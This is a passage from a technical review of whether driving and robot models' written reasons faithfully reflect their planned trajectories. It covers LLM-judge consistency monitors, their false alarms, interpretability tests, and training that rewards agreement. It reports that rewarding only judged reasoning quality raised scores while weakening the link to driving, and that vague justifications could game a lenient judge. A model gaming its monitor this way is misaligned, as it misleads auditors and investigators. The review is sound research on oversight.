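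The "ego-frame" monitor instead gives another model, called the judge, the trace and selected points from the trajectory, measured from the car's starting position and heading. The judge scores how well the two match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The "lane-aware" monitor adds each point's distance from the centre of the lane, using a detailed map.

One trace shows why the lane matters. The planner proposed nudging left around a trash bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and the judge that saw only the trajectory points raised an alarm. However, the lane bent to the right, and the car did nudge left relative to the lane's centre, from 0.96 metres right of it to 0.54 metres left.

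To compare the monitors, Yu and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real mismatches that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct, a precision of 0.84. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches, a recall of 0.81, and its F1 was 0.82. Without lane information, the same judge raised 33 alarms, of which 18 were correct, and its F1 was 0.61. The phrase list had an F1 of 0.38.

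| Judge | F1 without the lane | F1 with the lane | Typical time per plan, with the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The lane data corrected false alarms on 21 different pairs, and on 16 of them the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre. The researchers also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to the new data, so the map may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result adds to the doubt about the stated-direction test by Manalu and colleagues, which would have counted the trash-bin plan as a contradiction. Their study used different scenes, so nobody can yet correct their figures.

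Even the lane-aware monitor has no information about other road users. Some judges rejected "keep distance to the lead vehicle" because the car accelerated slightly, although they had no data on the gap. At the crossing, such a monitor could confirm that the car slows, but not that it lets the pedestrian pass, because that depends on where she is.

### False alarms in a moving car

The best monitor raised 25 alarms and caught all 7 unsafe plans that did not match their traces. The other 18 alarms were for safe plans. Of these, 14 identified real but harmless mismatches, and 4 were mistakes by the judge.

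An auditor with stored logs would find seven of the nine unsafe plans by reading the flagged quarter, while a random quarter would contain about two. The auditor needs the map as well as the log, and someone has to remove the unreliable traces first.

At the same rate of 18 false alarms per 91 safe plans, a car making ten plans a second would get about two false alarms every second. Braking at each one would endanger the driver behind. Ordinary driving would probably involve fewer harmless mismatches than this varied sample, but it would also involve far fewer unsafe plans. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise roughly 2,500 false alarms for every correct one.

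A developer can reduce the monitor's false alarms, but it will then miss more mismatches. When the lane-aware monitor raised an alarm only for the lowest score, 77% to 88% of its alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but it caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. Requiring two flagged plans in a row raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 for the Qwen judge and lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60. This rule seems sensible for a car that replans every tenth of a second, since a single bad plan may be replaced before the car has driven much of it.

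Speed is another obstacle. At 40 km/h, the car covers about 42 metres while DeepSeek judges one plan and about 340 metres while Qwen does. Jev picks a score without writing any text and is almost as fast as the planner, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent plans, compared with 4 for Opus. No one has tested whether a car would drive more safely if it acted on these flags. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), driving systems that guarantee a constraint still rely mainly on rule-based checks outside the planner.

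The monitors compared well with two simple alternatives that do not use the text. One flags unusual camera images and caught at most three of the nine unsafe plans. The other raises an alarm when another road user is about two seconds away or less, and it caught four unsafe plans while also flagging 33 safe ones. On 15 further unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor flagged between 7 and 10, depending on the judge, but the lane data gave no clear advantage on these plans.

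### Scores that depend on keywords

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) scored Alpamayo-R1 without human readers. The model ran three times on each of 100 clips, with different random seeds. The paper reports an "overall fidelity" of 42.5%, which is the average of two scores, 35.3% for the objects in the scene and 49.6% for the car's actions. The paper describes this average as text that matches the scene less than half the time, but it does not measure how often the text matches the scene.

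For the object score, a program searches the trace for words that stand for ten kinds of object and compares them with automatic labels of the scene. With *M* for the objects mentioned, *P* for those present and *R* for those present and near enough to count as relevant, the score is

|*M* ∩ *P*| / |*M* ∪ *R*|

The score divides the number of objects that are both mentioned and present by the number that are mentioned, relevant or both. If there is a vehicle ahead, another in the next lane and a person on the pavement, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" scores one out of three, even though it is true and gives a good reason for the plan. The Alpamayo models write a single sentence about the cause of a decision, so they were always going to score low on a measure that rewards complete lists.

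Nguyen and colleagues found evidence that the models have good reason to leave some things out of their explanations. Alpamayo 1.5 almost always mentioned a car stopped outside its path when the car was more than 20 metres away. It did so only 72% of the time at 10 to 20 metres, as the car shifted to the edge of the view and stopped mattering.

The most alarming figure in the paper by Mayumu and colleagues is 94 outputs that missed a pedestrian. With three outputs per clip, these could come from as few as 32 clips. The scoring rule counts anyone within 30 metres of the car along the road, ahead or behind, and within 15 metres to either side. A person on the pavement whom the car has already passed therefore counts as missed if the trace leaves her out. Some of the omissions may be serious, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the harmless ones.

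The action rules have a similar problem. A stated stop passes only if the car is moving slower than 0.5 m/s at the end of the trajectory. A car that brakes steadily from 40 km/h for a crosswalk 40 metres away needs just over seven seconds to stop, but the trajectory lasts only 6.4 seconds. The car is still moving at about 1.2 m/s when the trajectory ends, so the rule counts a good stop as a failure. This could explain some of the 37.9% of stated stops in which, according to Mayumu and colleagues, the car kept going. The perfect scores for keeping the lane and nudging are also suspicious, because the paper gives rules only for stopping, slowing and turning.

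The mean consistency between text and trajectory was 48.3%, and 160 outputs (53.3%) had "low consistency". The researchers list only 78 mismatches, so at least 82 outputs scored low without a listed mismatch, perhaps because the program found no action in them that it could check. The 78 mismatches amount to 26% of the outputs, which is probably a better guide than the 48.3%, although the rule for stops inflates it as well.

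Their formal definition of faithfulness points the wrong way for an auditor. They call a model perfectly faithful if

*I*(*R*; *T* | *X*) ≈ 0

where *R* is the reasoning, *T* the trajectory, *X* the input, and *I* measures how much the reasoning reveals about the trajectory to someone who already knows the input. A planner that ignores its text completely meets this condition. A planner that sometimes writes "yield" and sometimes "keep speed" for the same images, and always does what it has written, fails it.

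In 88 of the 100 clips, changing only the random seed changed the trace, which is a useful result despite the scoring. An auditor who reads a single logged trace sees one of several explanations the model might have written for the same scene.

### Reasons that change in fog

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 clips and compared its outputs before and after disturbing the camera images. They applied eight disturbances to each clip: four levels of random pixel noise, darker and brighter images, and two densities of artificial fog. In 10,525 of the 15,968 comparisons, the reasoning trace stayed the same word for word, and the trajectory moved by an average of 4.1 metres. In the other 5,443, the trace changed and the trajectory moved by an average of 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as far.

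These distances are larger than the typical gap between the trajectories, because each is the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 points. Two trajectories a constant distance *d* apart score √64 × *d*, or 8*d*. A score of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a constant gap of about 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre.

The severity of the disturbance explains part of the link. Between the mildest and the heaviest noise, the share of changed traces rose from 18% to 53%, and across the eight disturbances that share correlated almost perfectly with how far the trajectories moved. Heavier noise would change both outputs more even if the text had no influence on the driving. But the link remains when the disturbance is held constant. In light fog, trajectories moved 13.5 times as far when the trace changed as when it did not, and under the heaviest noise 2.7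 times as far.

The scene can also affect both the text and the driving. Fog may hide a distant pedestrian but leave a truck plainly visible. If a car's text and brakes respond to the image separately, fog that hides the pedestrian would change both, so changes in the text would predict changes in the driving without causing them. In *When and How Severely*, a follow-up on the same data, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found that 26.5% of clips kept their trace under all eight disturbances and 2.5% lost it under every one, which suggests that some scenes are more fragile. They describe the link between changes in the text and changes in the driving as correlational. Mayumu and colleagues, who were less careful, blurred and partly covered the front camera's images and called the model's response "faithful" in the 221 of 265 cases where both outputs changed.

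In the follow-up, once the trace had changed at all, the amount of changed wording made no difference to how far the trajectory moved. Severity also made little difference at that point, with an average of 21.0 metres for brighter images and 23.3 for the heaviest noise. Of the changed traces, 71% still described the same type of action. If the meaning of the trace steered the car, the trajectory should have moved less in those cases, but the follow-up does not report that comparison.

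Random numbers might account for some of this. The model uses them to pick its words and then to start the trajectory. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the seed before each run, but they don't mention resetting it between the two stages. If both stages draw on one sequence of random numbers, a longer or shorter trace would make the trajectory start from different numbers, and the plan would shift regardless of what the new words meant. An unchanged trace would keep the starting numbers the same. Mayumu and colleagues measured a spread of about a metre between trajectories sampled from the same disturbed images, so this effect could account for a substantial part of the 2.7 metres.

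A researcher could settle whether the text contributed to the shift by giving the trajectory its own fixed seed, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their edits, and then combining the foggy images with the trace from the clear ones. If the trajectory moved back towards the one from the clear images, the text would have caused at least part of the shift. The only direct intervention in *Lost in Fog* cut the trace to a single token, which raised the average error from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. R1 evidently drives a little better with its text than without it, but this doesn't show that the meaning of the text is responsible.

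Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a changed trace as an alarm. In their data, 83% of these alarms coincided with a large movement of the trajectory, and the alarms caught 65% of such movements. A car in real fog has no clear copy of the image for comparison, so they suggest comparing consecutive frames. Comparing exact wording would probably fail because the trace often changes when only the seed does. The monitor would have to compare the decisions the traces describe.

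### Choosing what to rerun

A mismatch between the stated reason and the planned trajectory can be a warning even if the text never influences the trajectory. The model produces both from the same images, so when they disagree, it may have interpreted the scene in two different ways, one of which may be dangerous.

Agreement between a stated reason and the scene or plan is less informative than a mismatch. ORION's text usually matched its speed, even though the meaning of the text did not drive the plan. In the simulator's pedestrian scenes, Nguyen and colleagues found that 60% to 72% of ORION's traces mentioned things that weren't there. The car that brakes for the van while truthfully describing the pedestrian would also pass every check by Yu and colleagues.

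An auditor with access to the model can start with the flagged plans and rerun those steps with the text or images changed. The auditor should also include a random sample of plans that matched their traces, because even a perfectly accurate consistency monitor would not flag an unsafe plan that matches its trace. Two of the nine unsafe plans in the main collection matched their traces, as did five of the fifteen from the hazardous scenes.

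## Measurements inside the model, and planners that reason without text

An auditor who reruns a flagged step with different text can learn whether the text affected the trajectory, but not how. A researcher who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can also examine what the model computes between the camera frames and the trajectory. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers (36 in Alpamayo 1.5). Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's internal states.

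| Method | What the researcher does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Reads how much weight the model gives to each token | Correlation |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to read a concept, such as "turn left", from internal states | Correlation: the information is present |
| Removal | Deletes or blocks a part and measures the damage | Cause: the output depends on that part |
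| Swapping | Copies internal states from one run into another | Cause: those states carry information that changes the output |

### Attention to the text

Attention is the easiest of these to measure, because the model computes it anyway. In *PARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured attention in π0.5, a robot model whose movements come from a separate network called the action expert. They first trained π0.5 on two common kinds of written reasoning, detailed plans and short labels for the current subtask. With both, the action expert attended mostly to the images and very little to the text. The researchers suspect that it learned to bypass the text because the images and the instruction already contained most of the same information.

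They then trained the same model with their own method, ARC. Its traces describe the current situation, the effect the next movement should have, and the movement that will produce that effect. After this training, the action expert's attention shifted substantially towards the text, especially the parts that link the current situation to the movement.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues treat this as a diagnostic, not as proof that the movements depend on the text. Their training results support that caution. When they trained π0.5 only on true traces, its movements changed little when given a trace that contradicted the scene. They had to add a training penalty to make the movements respond more.

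Attention to a word's position may also have little to do with the word. By the time the action expert reads that position, earlier layers may have copied information from the images into it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows that language models can store useful results at positions that hold only meaningless dots. In one test, the researchers copied the stored states at 100 dots from one addition problem into another. The first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Alpamayo's trajectory generator could likewise get information from the position of "pedestrian" that the word itself doesn't express.

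Blocking attention gives stronger evidence of what a model relies on than measuring attention does. *VLA-Trace* (2026) stops a robot model's action positions from attending to chosen tokens, such as the instruction, and measures how the action changes. Song and colleagues found that 19% of attention in their driving model went to the reasoning, and blocking it would show whether the model needed that reasoning.

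### Information that is present but perhaps unused

Babu, Coors and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token*, trained probes on ORION, the driving model that passes its plan to the trajectory generator in a single planning token. The probes tried to read the navigation command, one of six options, which ORION's language model never receives as text. Guessing would give 16.7% accuracy. After the first of 32 layers, the probe reached 97.7%. (Frames from the same route could appear in both the training and the test data, so the true figure may be lower.)

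ORION's own trajectory generator could not use the planning token at that stage. When the researchers fed it the token from each layer, the average error reached its minimum of 2.11 metres only at the last layer. A small trained adapter could recover much of the missing accuracy from the first layer, so the information was already there, but in a form the generator couldn't use. An auditor who finds "pedestrian" in a planner's internal states therefore can't conclude from that alone that it caused the braking.

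Editing a model's internal state often has little effect on its actions, even when the state can be read. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes agents whose internal states show how settled their choice of action is. Pushing those states towards a particular action produced it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing in a random direction. Swapping the entire state of the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that pushing the states of the robot policy π0.5 towards "red" or "yellow" did not reliably send the robot to the bag of chips of that colour. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. In such cases the model may still use the information, but in a form that the edit missed.

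### Whether reasoning and driving use the same parts

In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) wanted to make Alpamayo 1.5 smaller by removing the parts it needs least. Using 100 driving clips, they estimated how much removing each part of the language model would harm its prediction of the reasoning text and of the trajectory. The rankings of parts by importance to each task largely agreed up to layer 21 and then diverged. In the last layers, text prediction depended mainly on what the model computed at text tokens, while trajectory prediction also depended on what it computed at image and motion-history tokens.

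Even at the reasoning tokens, the rankings agreed poorly in much of the network. The parts that help write the next word of a reason often differ from the parts that pass information from that reason to the trajectory generator.

The researchers then removed the least important parts and tested what was left. The trajectory error in the table is the average distance between the recorded drive and the best of six trajectories. The last column shows the typical probability the model gave to each token of the full model's reasoning, converted from the researchers' measure of text prediction.

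| Version of Alpamayo 1.5 | Trajectory error | Correct answers about driving scenes | Probability per reasoning token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.84 m | 73% | 84% |
| 24% removed, keeping parts important for text | 1.58 m | 30% | 73% |
| 24% removed, keeping parts important for the trajectory | 1.01 m | 37% | 56% |
| 24% removed, keeping parts important for either | 0.95 m | 69% | 78% |

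The version of Alpamayo that kept the parts for the trajectory answered no more than 38% of the questions correctly, which is the score a model would get by always answering "yes". Its trajectories were only 17 centimetres worse than the full model's, so Alpamayo evidently keeps much of its driving ability when it can no longer answer questions about the road.

The version that kept the parts for text is more worrying for an auditor. It still predicted the full model's reasoning fairly well, but it scored worse on the questions than always answering "yes" would, and in one scene it missed a traffic light and said there was none. A compressed model could therefore keep producing familiar reasoning after losing much of its ability to interpret the scene.

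These removals show which parts each task depends on, but not whether the trajectory depends on the text. Kim and colleagues removed 30% of the parameters and found that the versions with the worst text also tended to drive badly. They suggest that the poor reasoning contributed, but the removals could also have damaged the driving directly. Giving a pruned model the full model's reasoning and checking whether its trajectory improves would help separate the two explanations.

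### Swapping internal states between runs

The most thorough swapping experiment so far is *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), which made more than 775,000 swaps in three robot models. In a typical pair of runs, the robot sees an apple and a banana, and the instruction names one or the other. The researchers copy the states that the action expert reads at one layer from the banana run into the apple run, and measure how far the hand's path moves towards the banana:

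E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

Here τ_o is the original path, τ_patch is the path after the swap, and τ_ref is the path when the instruction names the other object. Using only the endpoints, if the original path ends at 0 cm, the swapped path at 11 cm and the reference path at 20 cm, then E = (11 × 20) / 20² = 0.55.

In the model MolmoBot, swapping layer 24 alone gave an E above 0.5, and swapping three neighbouring layers brought it close to 0.7. Most other layers had little effect. The researchers checked this by training a version whose action expert reads only three of the 36 layers. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated tasks, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they adapted the original to read a single layer, it succeeded in 44.5% of tasks with layer 24 but only 17.8% with layer 12.

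A similar map of Alpamayo would show an auditor where to look. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt Alpamayo's cache for the sentences they inserted, which is close to a swap, but this changed the words and the stored states together. A researcher could instead erase the pedestrian from the images, force the model to write the same sentence as before, and copy only the states at that sentence's positions into the original run. If the car then braked less, those positions would carry information from the images that the words alone don't account for.

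Each swap needs another run of the model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the estimate with real swaps and found it reliable for NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of approximation for their importance scores, but they also went on to remove the parts.

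Wulff and Cangelosi also found that reversing a direction word, such as "left", had some of the largest effects on GR00T's actions while barely changing the overall pattern of its internal states. A monitor that checked only for large internal changes could therefore miss some of those that most affect the model's actions.

Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a part's measured effect can also depend on the state of other parts. If the images and the text each carry enough information to make the car brake, the car still brakes when only one of them is swapped, so both look unimportant.

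This kind of evidence seems to be missing in medicine. The October review by Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that traced causes through a model's internal states or compared those states with its written reasoning. Nothing technical prevents such studies, because LLaVA-Med and MedGemma have public weights. A researcher could swap the states behind "the heart appears enlarged" as easily as those behind an everyday word like "banana".

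### Planners that shorten, skip or replace the text

A moving car may not have time for the model to write out its reasoning. Kim and colleagues timed the full Alpamayo 1.5 at 1,342 milliseconds per plan: 691 to process the input, 27 for each token of reasoning and 212 to generate the trajectory. The remaining 438 milliseconds, about a third of the total, is enough for 16 tokens of reasoning. At 40 km/h, the car travels nearly five metres while the model writes them.

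*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports about four seconds per plan on a DGX Spark, a compact NVIDIA computer. Generating the text took one to two seconds of that. Both results are far slower than the tenth of a second NVIDIA reported for its own set-up.

Alpamayo can generate several trajectories for the same scene, normally with a separate reason for each. Jeon and colleagues made it generate one reason for all of them. With other improvements, this cut the time for six trajectories from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds and raised the error of the best one only from 0.73 to 0.74 metres. They consider the result just as interpretable, because the text still feeds into every trajectory. But a reason shared by six different trajectories cannot explain why the car took one rather than another. To explain that, the log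 would also need to include the other five trajectories and the rule used to choose among them.

Other planners write reasons only in difficult scenes, as AutoVLA does, or replace written reasoning with internal states that nobody reads. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by Tang and colleagues, describes OneVL, which reasons through internal states at six positions, four for visual information and two for language. OneVL took 4.46 seconds per plan, compared with 6.58 for a version with written reasoning, and scored slightly higher (88.8 against 88.3).

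*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes a model that reasons in about 12 × K × B internal tokens, where K is the number of reasoning steps and B is the number of alternatives it explores. Two steps with two alternatives take about 48 tokens, compared with 70 to 80 for a written explanation.

*Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, cites speedups of five to ten times for this approach. A planner can speed up that much only if writing text took at least 80% of its original planning time. Dropping the sentence that Alpamayo 1.5 writes would make its planning only about one and a half times as fast.

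### What remains to log without a sentence

Internal reasoning can also lack useful content. *LaST-VLA* (2026) reports that planning got worse when the internal steps had no training target of their own, and the *Rethinking* review describes such steps as collapsing into trivial content. Developers therefore often train these steps to predict something checkable, such as how the scene will develop. An auditor can use the same predictions to check, for example, whether the planner predicted that a pedestrian would step out.

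Tang and colleagues recommend decoding or probing these states for motion and risk, and checking that each state follows plausibly from the last. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's internal numbers into more readable features, to driving models. As with ORION's probes, the planner may not use the information that any of these methods let an auditor read. A sentence decoded from the states afterwards would also be an explanation that needs testing.

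The other fields of the log stay the same. If exact replay works, the investigator can recompute the internal states, so they don't have to be stored. If replay might fail, the amount of storage needed for them varies enormously with the planner's design.

ORION's planning token consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at four bytes each. Babu and colleagues found that random draws moved the resulting trajectory by less than a millimetre. An auditor can therefore reproduce the plan from the token, the generator and the navigation command, which selects among several candidate trajectories.

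Alpamayo's generator reads a far larger cache, which Jeon and colleagues measured at 454 megabytes per trajectory. At ten plans a second, storing this cache for the 14 seconds around a collision would take 64 gigabytes, about 200 times as much as the exact camera images in the earlier storage estimate. Storing only the states at 20 reasoning tokens would take roughly 3 megabytes per plan, or 0.4 gigabytes for the same 14 seconds. That amount is practical to store, but it would leave out the image states that the generator also reads.

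### The access an auditor would need

An auditor needs the model's weights, the software that runs them, and permission to record and overwrite internal states to make any of these measurements. Being able to send inputs and receive plans is not enough. The auditor also needs the exact version that drove the car or wrote the prescription, including any pruning, because Kim and colleagues' smaller models differed sharply in their ability to describe a scene even when they drove about equally well.

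The UN recorder rules do not list weights or internal states among the data to keep. Once the EU AI Act's duties apply to medical devices, the body that assesses a high-risk device may request the trained model and its parameters if other means of checking it have failed. This right does not cover vehicles, and because it belongs to the assessor before sale, it is of little help to someone investigating an accident.

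A manufacturer that wants to keep its weights secret could run the auditor's tests on its own computers. The log should then contain a hash of the weights for every plan, so that the auditor can check that the tested model is the one that was in the car.

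## Attempts to build planners whose reasons determine their plans

The training of most driving VLAs doesn't force their trajectories to depend on their reasons. Several groups have tried to build in that dependence, most by changing the training, either to reward good reasons or to include more reliable examples of them. Others restrict what the language model can pass to the rest of the system. Training has made reasons and plans agree more often, but developers have measured little else. The restrictions give firmer guarantees, but only for decisions that can be reduced to an instruction or a rule.

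### Labels and rewards in Alpamayo-R1

For NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators label driving clips by listing possible causes before they see how the driver reacts. In many older collections of driving explanations, annotators watched the whole clip first, so their reasons could cite events that the car had not yet encountered. NVIDIA picks a moment about half a second before the driver reacts. At the crossing, an annotator would watch the two seconds up to that moment and list what might matter, such as the pedestrian stepping off the kerb. She would then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from the closed list, and write a sentence linking it to the causes she had listed. NVIDIA calls this sentence a chain of causation. People produce or verify roughly a tenth of these labels, and models such as GPT-5 write the rest by a similar procedure.

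The label is still an annotator's opinion about why the driver braked. If the driver was reacting to the van, an annotator who noticed only the pedestrian would record the wrong cause, and the model would learn it.

Training on these labels did improve the driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six trajectories had an error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for a model trained on trajectories alone. The car left the road in 11% of 75 simulated scenarios, down from 17%. The paper also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but this is a fall from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scenario.

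NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, with a reward in three parts:

- **Quality of reasoning.** A large reasoning model compares the new reason with the label and gives it 0 to 5 points.
- **Agreement with the action.** A program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate", and compares them with the behaviour stated in the text. A match earns 1 and a mismatch 0. Text that the program cannot interpret also earns 0.
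- **Quality of the trajectory.** The model loses points for departing from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky movement.

| Rewards used | Reasoning score | Agreement | Trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| All three | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

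The paper's headline gains, 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in agreement, come from the third row. NVIDIA measured them on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, one-twentieth the size of the first released version.

The second row matters most for an auditor. When only the judge's score counted, it rose sharply, but the trajectories matched the reasons less often. A developer can therefore make a model's explanations look much better while weakening their connection to the driving.

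Adding the agreement reward corrected this, but a model can get that reward either by changing its trajectory to fit its text or by writing text to fit the trajectory it would have produced anyway, and the program scores both the same. The reinforcement learning also acts on trajectory tokens that the language model writes, whereas the car follows the output of a separate generator, so any stronger link between text and trajectory has to carry over to that generator. The edits to Alpamayo 1.5 suggest that some of it may have carried over.

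In *Drive-R1*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) reward a model according to the trajectories and manoeuvres it predicts after reasoning, so that training favours reasoning that helps planning. The model outperformed earlier ones on two driving benchmarks, but this is not evidence that its plans depend on its written reasoning.

### A critic for every link in the trace

Foutter and colleagues first checked whether driving and stated reasons improve together. An annotator compared the reasoning text of two Alpamayo versions, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 driving scenes. The trajectories often improved in scenes where the text had stayed the same or become worse. But sideways error fell most reliably where the text had also improved, so the researchers call the connection inconclusive.

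Given this comparison, a manufacturer can't cite better driving as evidence of better explanations. The comparison doesn't show that the model plans without using its text, however, because training can also improve the path a generator produces from the same sentence.

Foutter and colleagues then built Pinocchio, a critic model that scores the five links in their formal definition, from the scene description to the trajectory. They collected 40,000 traces, including some with parts swapped and some with planted contradictions, and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label each link as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority label of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. They trained Pinocchio on Gemini's labels, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on traces not used in training.

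During training, the planner's reward for consistency is the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities:

r = ln P₁ + ln P₂ + ln P₃ + ln P₄ + ln P₅

If Pinocchio gives each of five links a 90% probability of being consistent, the reward is 5 × ln 0.9, or about −0.5. If one link contains a clear contradiction and its probability drops to 1%, the reward falls to about −5.0, even though the other four links stay at 90%.

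The researchers combined this with a reward for accurate trajectories. They trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany.

| Training | All links consistent | Text matches scene | Trajectory matches justification | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for trajectory accuracy | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
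| Judge comparing output with the label | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio and trajectory accuracy | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

The paper's improvements of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences from the third and second rows, respectively. On American scenes, Pinocchio's planner led the judge's by only 2.4 points. It did worse than the judge's planner at describing the scene, which is also one of the links Pinocchio scores least accurately.

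To test planners on rare events, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 scenes. A planner succeeded if its text and trajectory both responded to the hazard and were consistent with each other. The Pinocchio planner succeeded in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%), which is the reported factor of 1.6. Judged on trajectory alone, the Pinocchio planner responded properly in 21 scenes and Alpamayo in about 10. The planner rewarded only for trajectory accuracy did so in 16, so the critic probably accounts for less than half of the Pinocchio planner's advantage over Alpamayo on this measure.

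### Faithful reasons or acceptable ones

Gemini labelled the critic's training data, painted the hazards and scored the results. If it consistently misses some kind of error, Pinocchio will have learned to miss it too, the planner will not have been trained to avoid it, and the final score will not show it. People checked Gemini's link labels only on traces from before this training, so they would also need to score the trained planner's output.

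Gemini is also instructed to count a justification as consistent with the trajectory if it is vague and makes no specific claim about the car's motion. For example, "The car proceeds with appropriate caution" would fit almost any trajectory. A planner could therefore raise its score by giving vaguer reasons, which would be less useful to an investigator. Comparing how many justifications name a specific manoeuvre before and after training would show whether this happened.

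Even a judge that made no errors could not tell whether a consistent planner uses its stated reasons to choose its trajectory. Two other rewards that Foutter and colleagues tried come closer to testing this. One is higher when the reasons make the planner more certain of its own trajectory. The other is higher when replacing the reasons with ones written for a different manoeuvre makes the trajectory less probable. Neither improved consistency much. After training with the first reward, 25.0% of traces were fully consistent, fewer than before training. The second reward resulted in 43.9%, about the same as rewarding accuracy alone.

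However, consistency is a poor measure of success for these two rewards, because a planner can depend more on its text without the text becoming truer. Only intervening on the trained planners' text could show whether the swapping reward worked.

A developer can do without a judge if the reasons contain numbers. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-arm model to state how far the hand will move and turn, whether the gripper will close, and where the hand will end up in the camera image. Their program compares each proposed movement with the statement and checks the stated end position using a predicted image of the outcome. The training leaves the main model unchanged and adjusts only the random numbers from which the action generator starts, favouring those that lead to matching movements. The average gap between stated and generated position fell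 from 0.401 to 0.171 cm, and agreement about the gripper rose from 69.8% to 91.8%.

In a test close to an intervention, an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the robot's reasoning when it went wrong, and the robot acted on the new text. These corrections raised success on a flower-insertion task from 26% to 66%, compared with 24% to 52% in a version without the special training. The text evidently influenced the robot's movements, and probably more so after the training.

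These "reasons" describe what the hand will do, but not why. No program could compare "the pedestrian has priority" with a trajectory in the same way. Zhang and colleagues leave higher-level reasoning to future work.

### Reasons copied from a rule-based planner

Annotators have to guess why a human driver braked, so Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, take their labels from rule-based planners, whose every step a program can record. In one example, the car is doing 4.3 m/s and a red light is 11.6 metres ahead. The planner calculates that it needs a gap of 12.9 metres, so it brakes gently, at 0.28 m/s², then repeats the calculation half a second later with new values. Software turns this record into sentences and pairs them with the resulting trajectory. The researchers used three such planners, chose the one that drove best in each type of scenario, and trained a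 4-billion-parameter vision-language-action model on the pairs.

These labels are faithful to the rule-based planner because its braking formula uses the distance to the light, so a different distance would have changed the braking.

The VLA that learns from them has no such formula. It learns to output the planner's text and trajectory from camera images and the car's recent motion. It could learn to predict each separately from the images. In the training examples, the text always fits the scene and the trajectory always fits the text, so no example shows the model whether to follow the text or the scene when they disagree.

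Gao and colleagues found that the VLA trained on detailed reasons matched the rule-based planners' trajectories in simulation more closely than one trained without reasons. With three cameras, its average error over three seconds was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the VLA trained without reasons, and 6.4% of its trajectories missed by more than a set threshold, compared with 8.3%.

The detailed text may explain much of this. It gives the car's speed after every half-second (4.2 m/s, then 3.8, then 3.2, and so on down to zero). Starting with the current speed, multiplying each speed by half a second and adding up the distances puts the car 10.57 metres ahead after five seconds, which is exactly where the target trajectory ends. A model that has written these speeds has almost finished its plan, so its trajectory may well depend on the text. But it could depend only on the speeds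 and not on the words "red traffic light".

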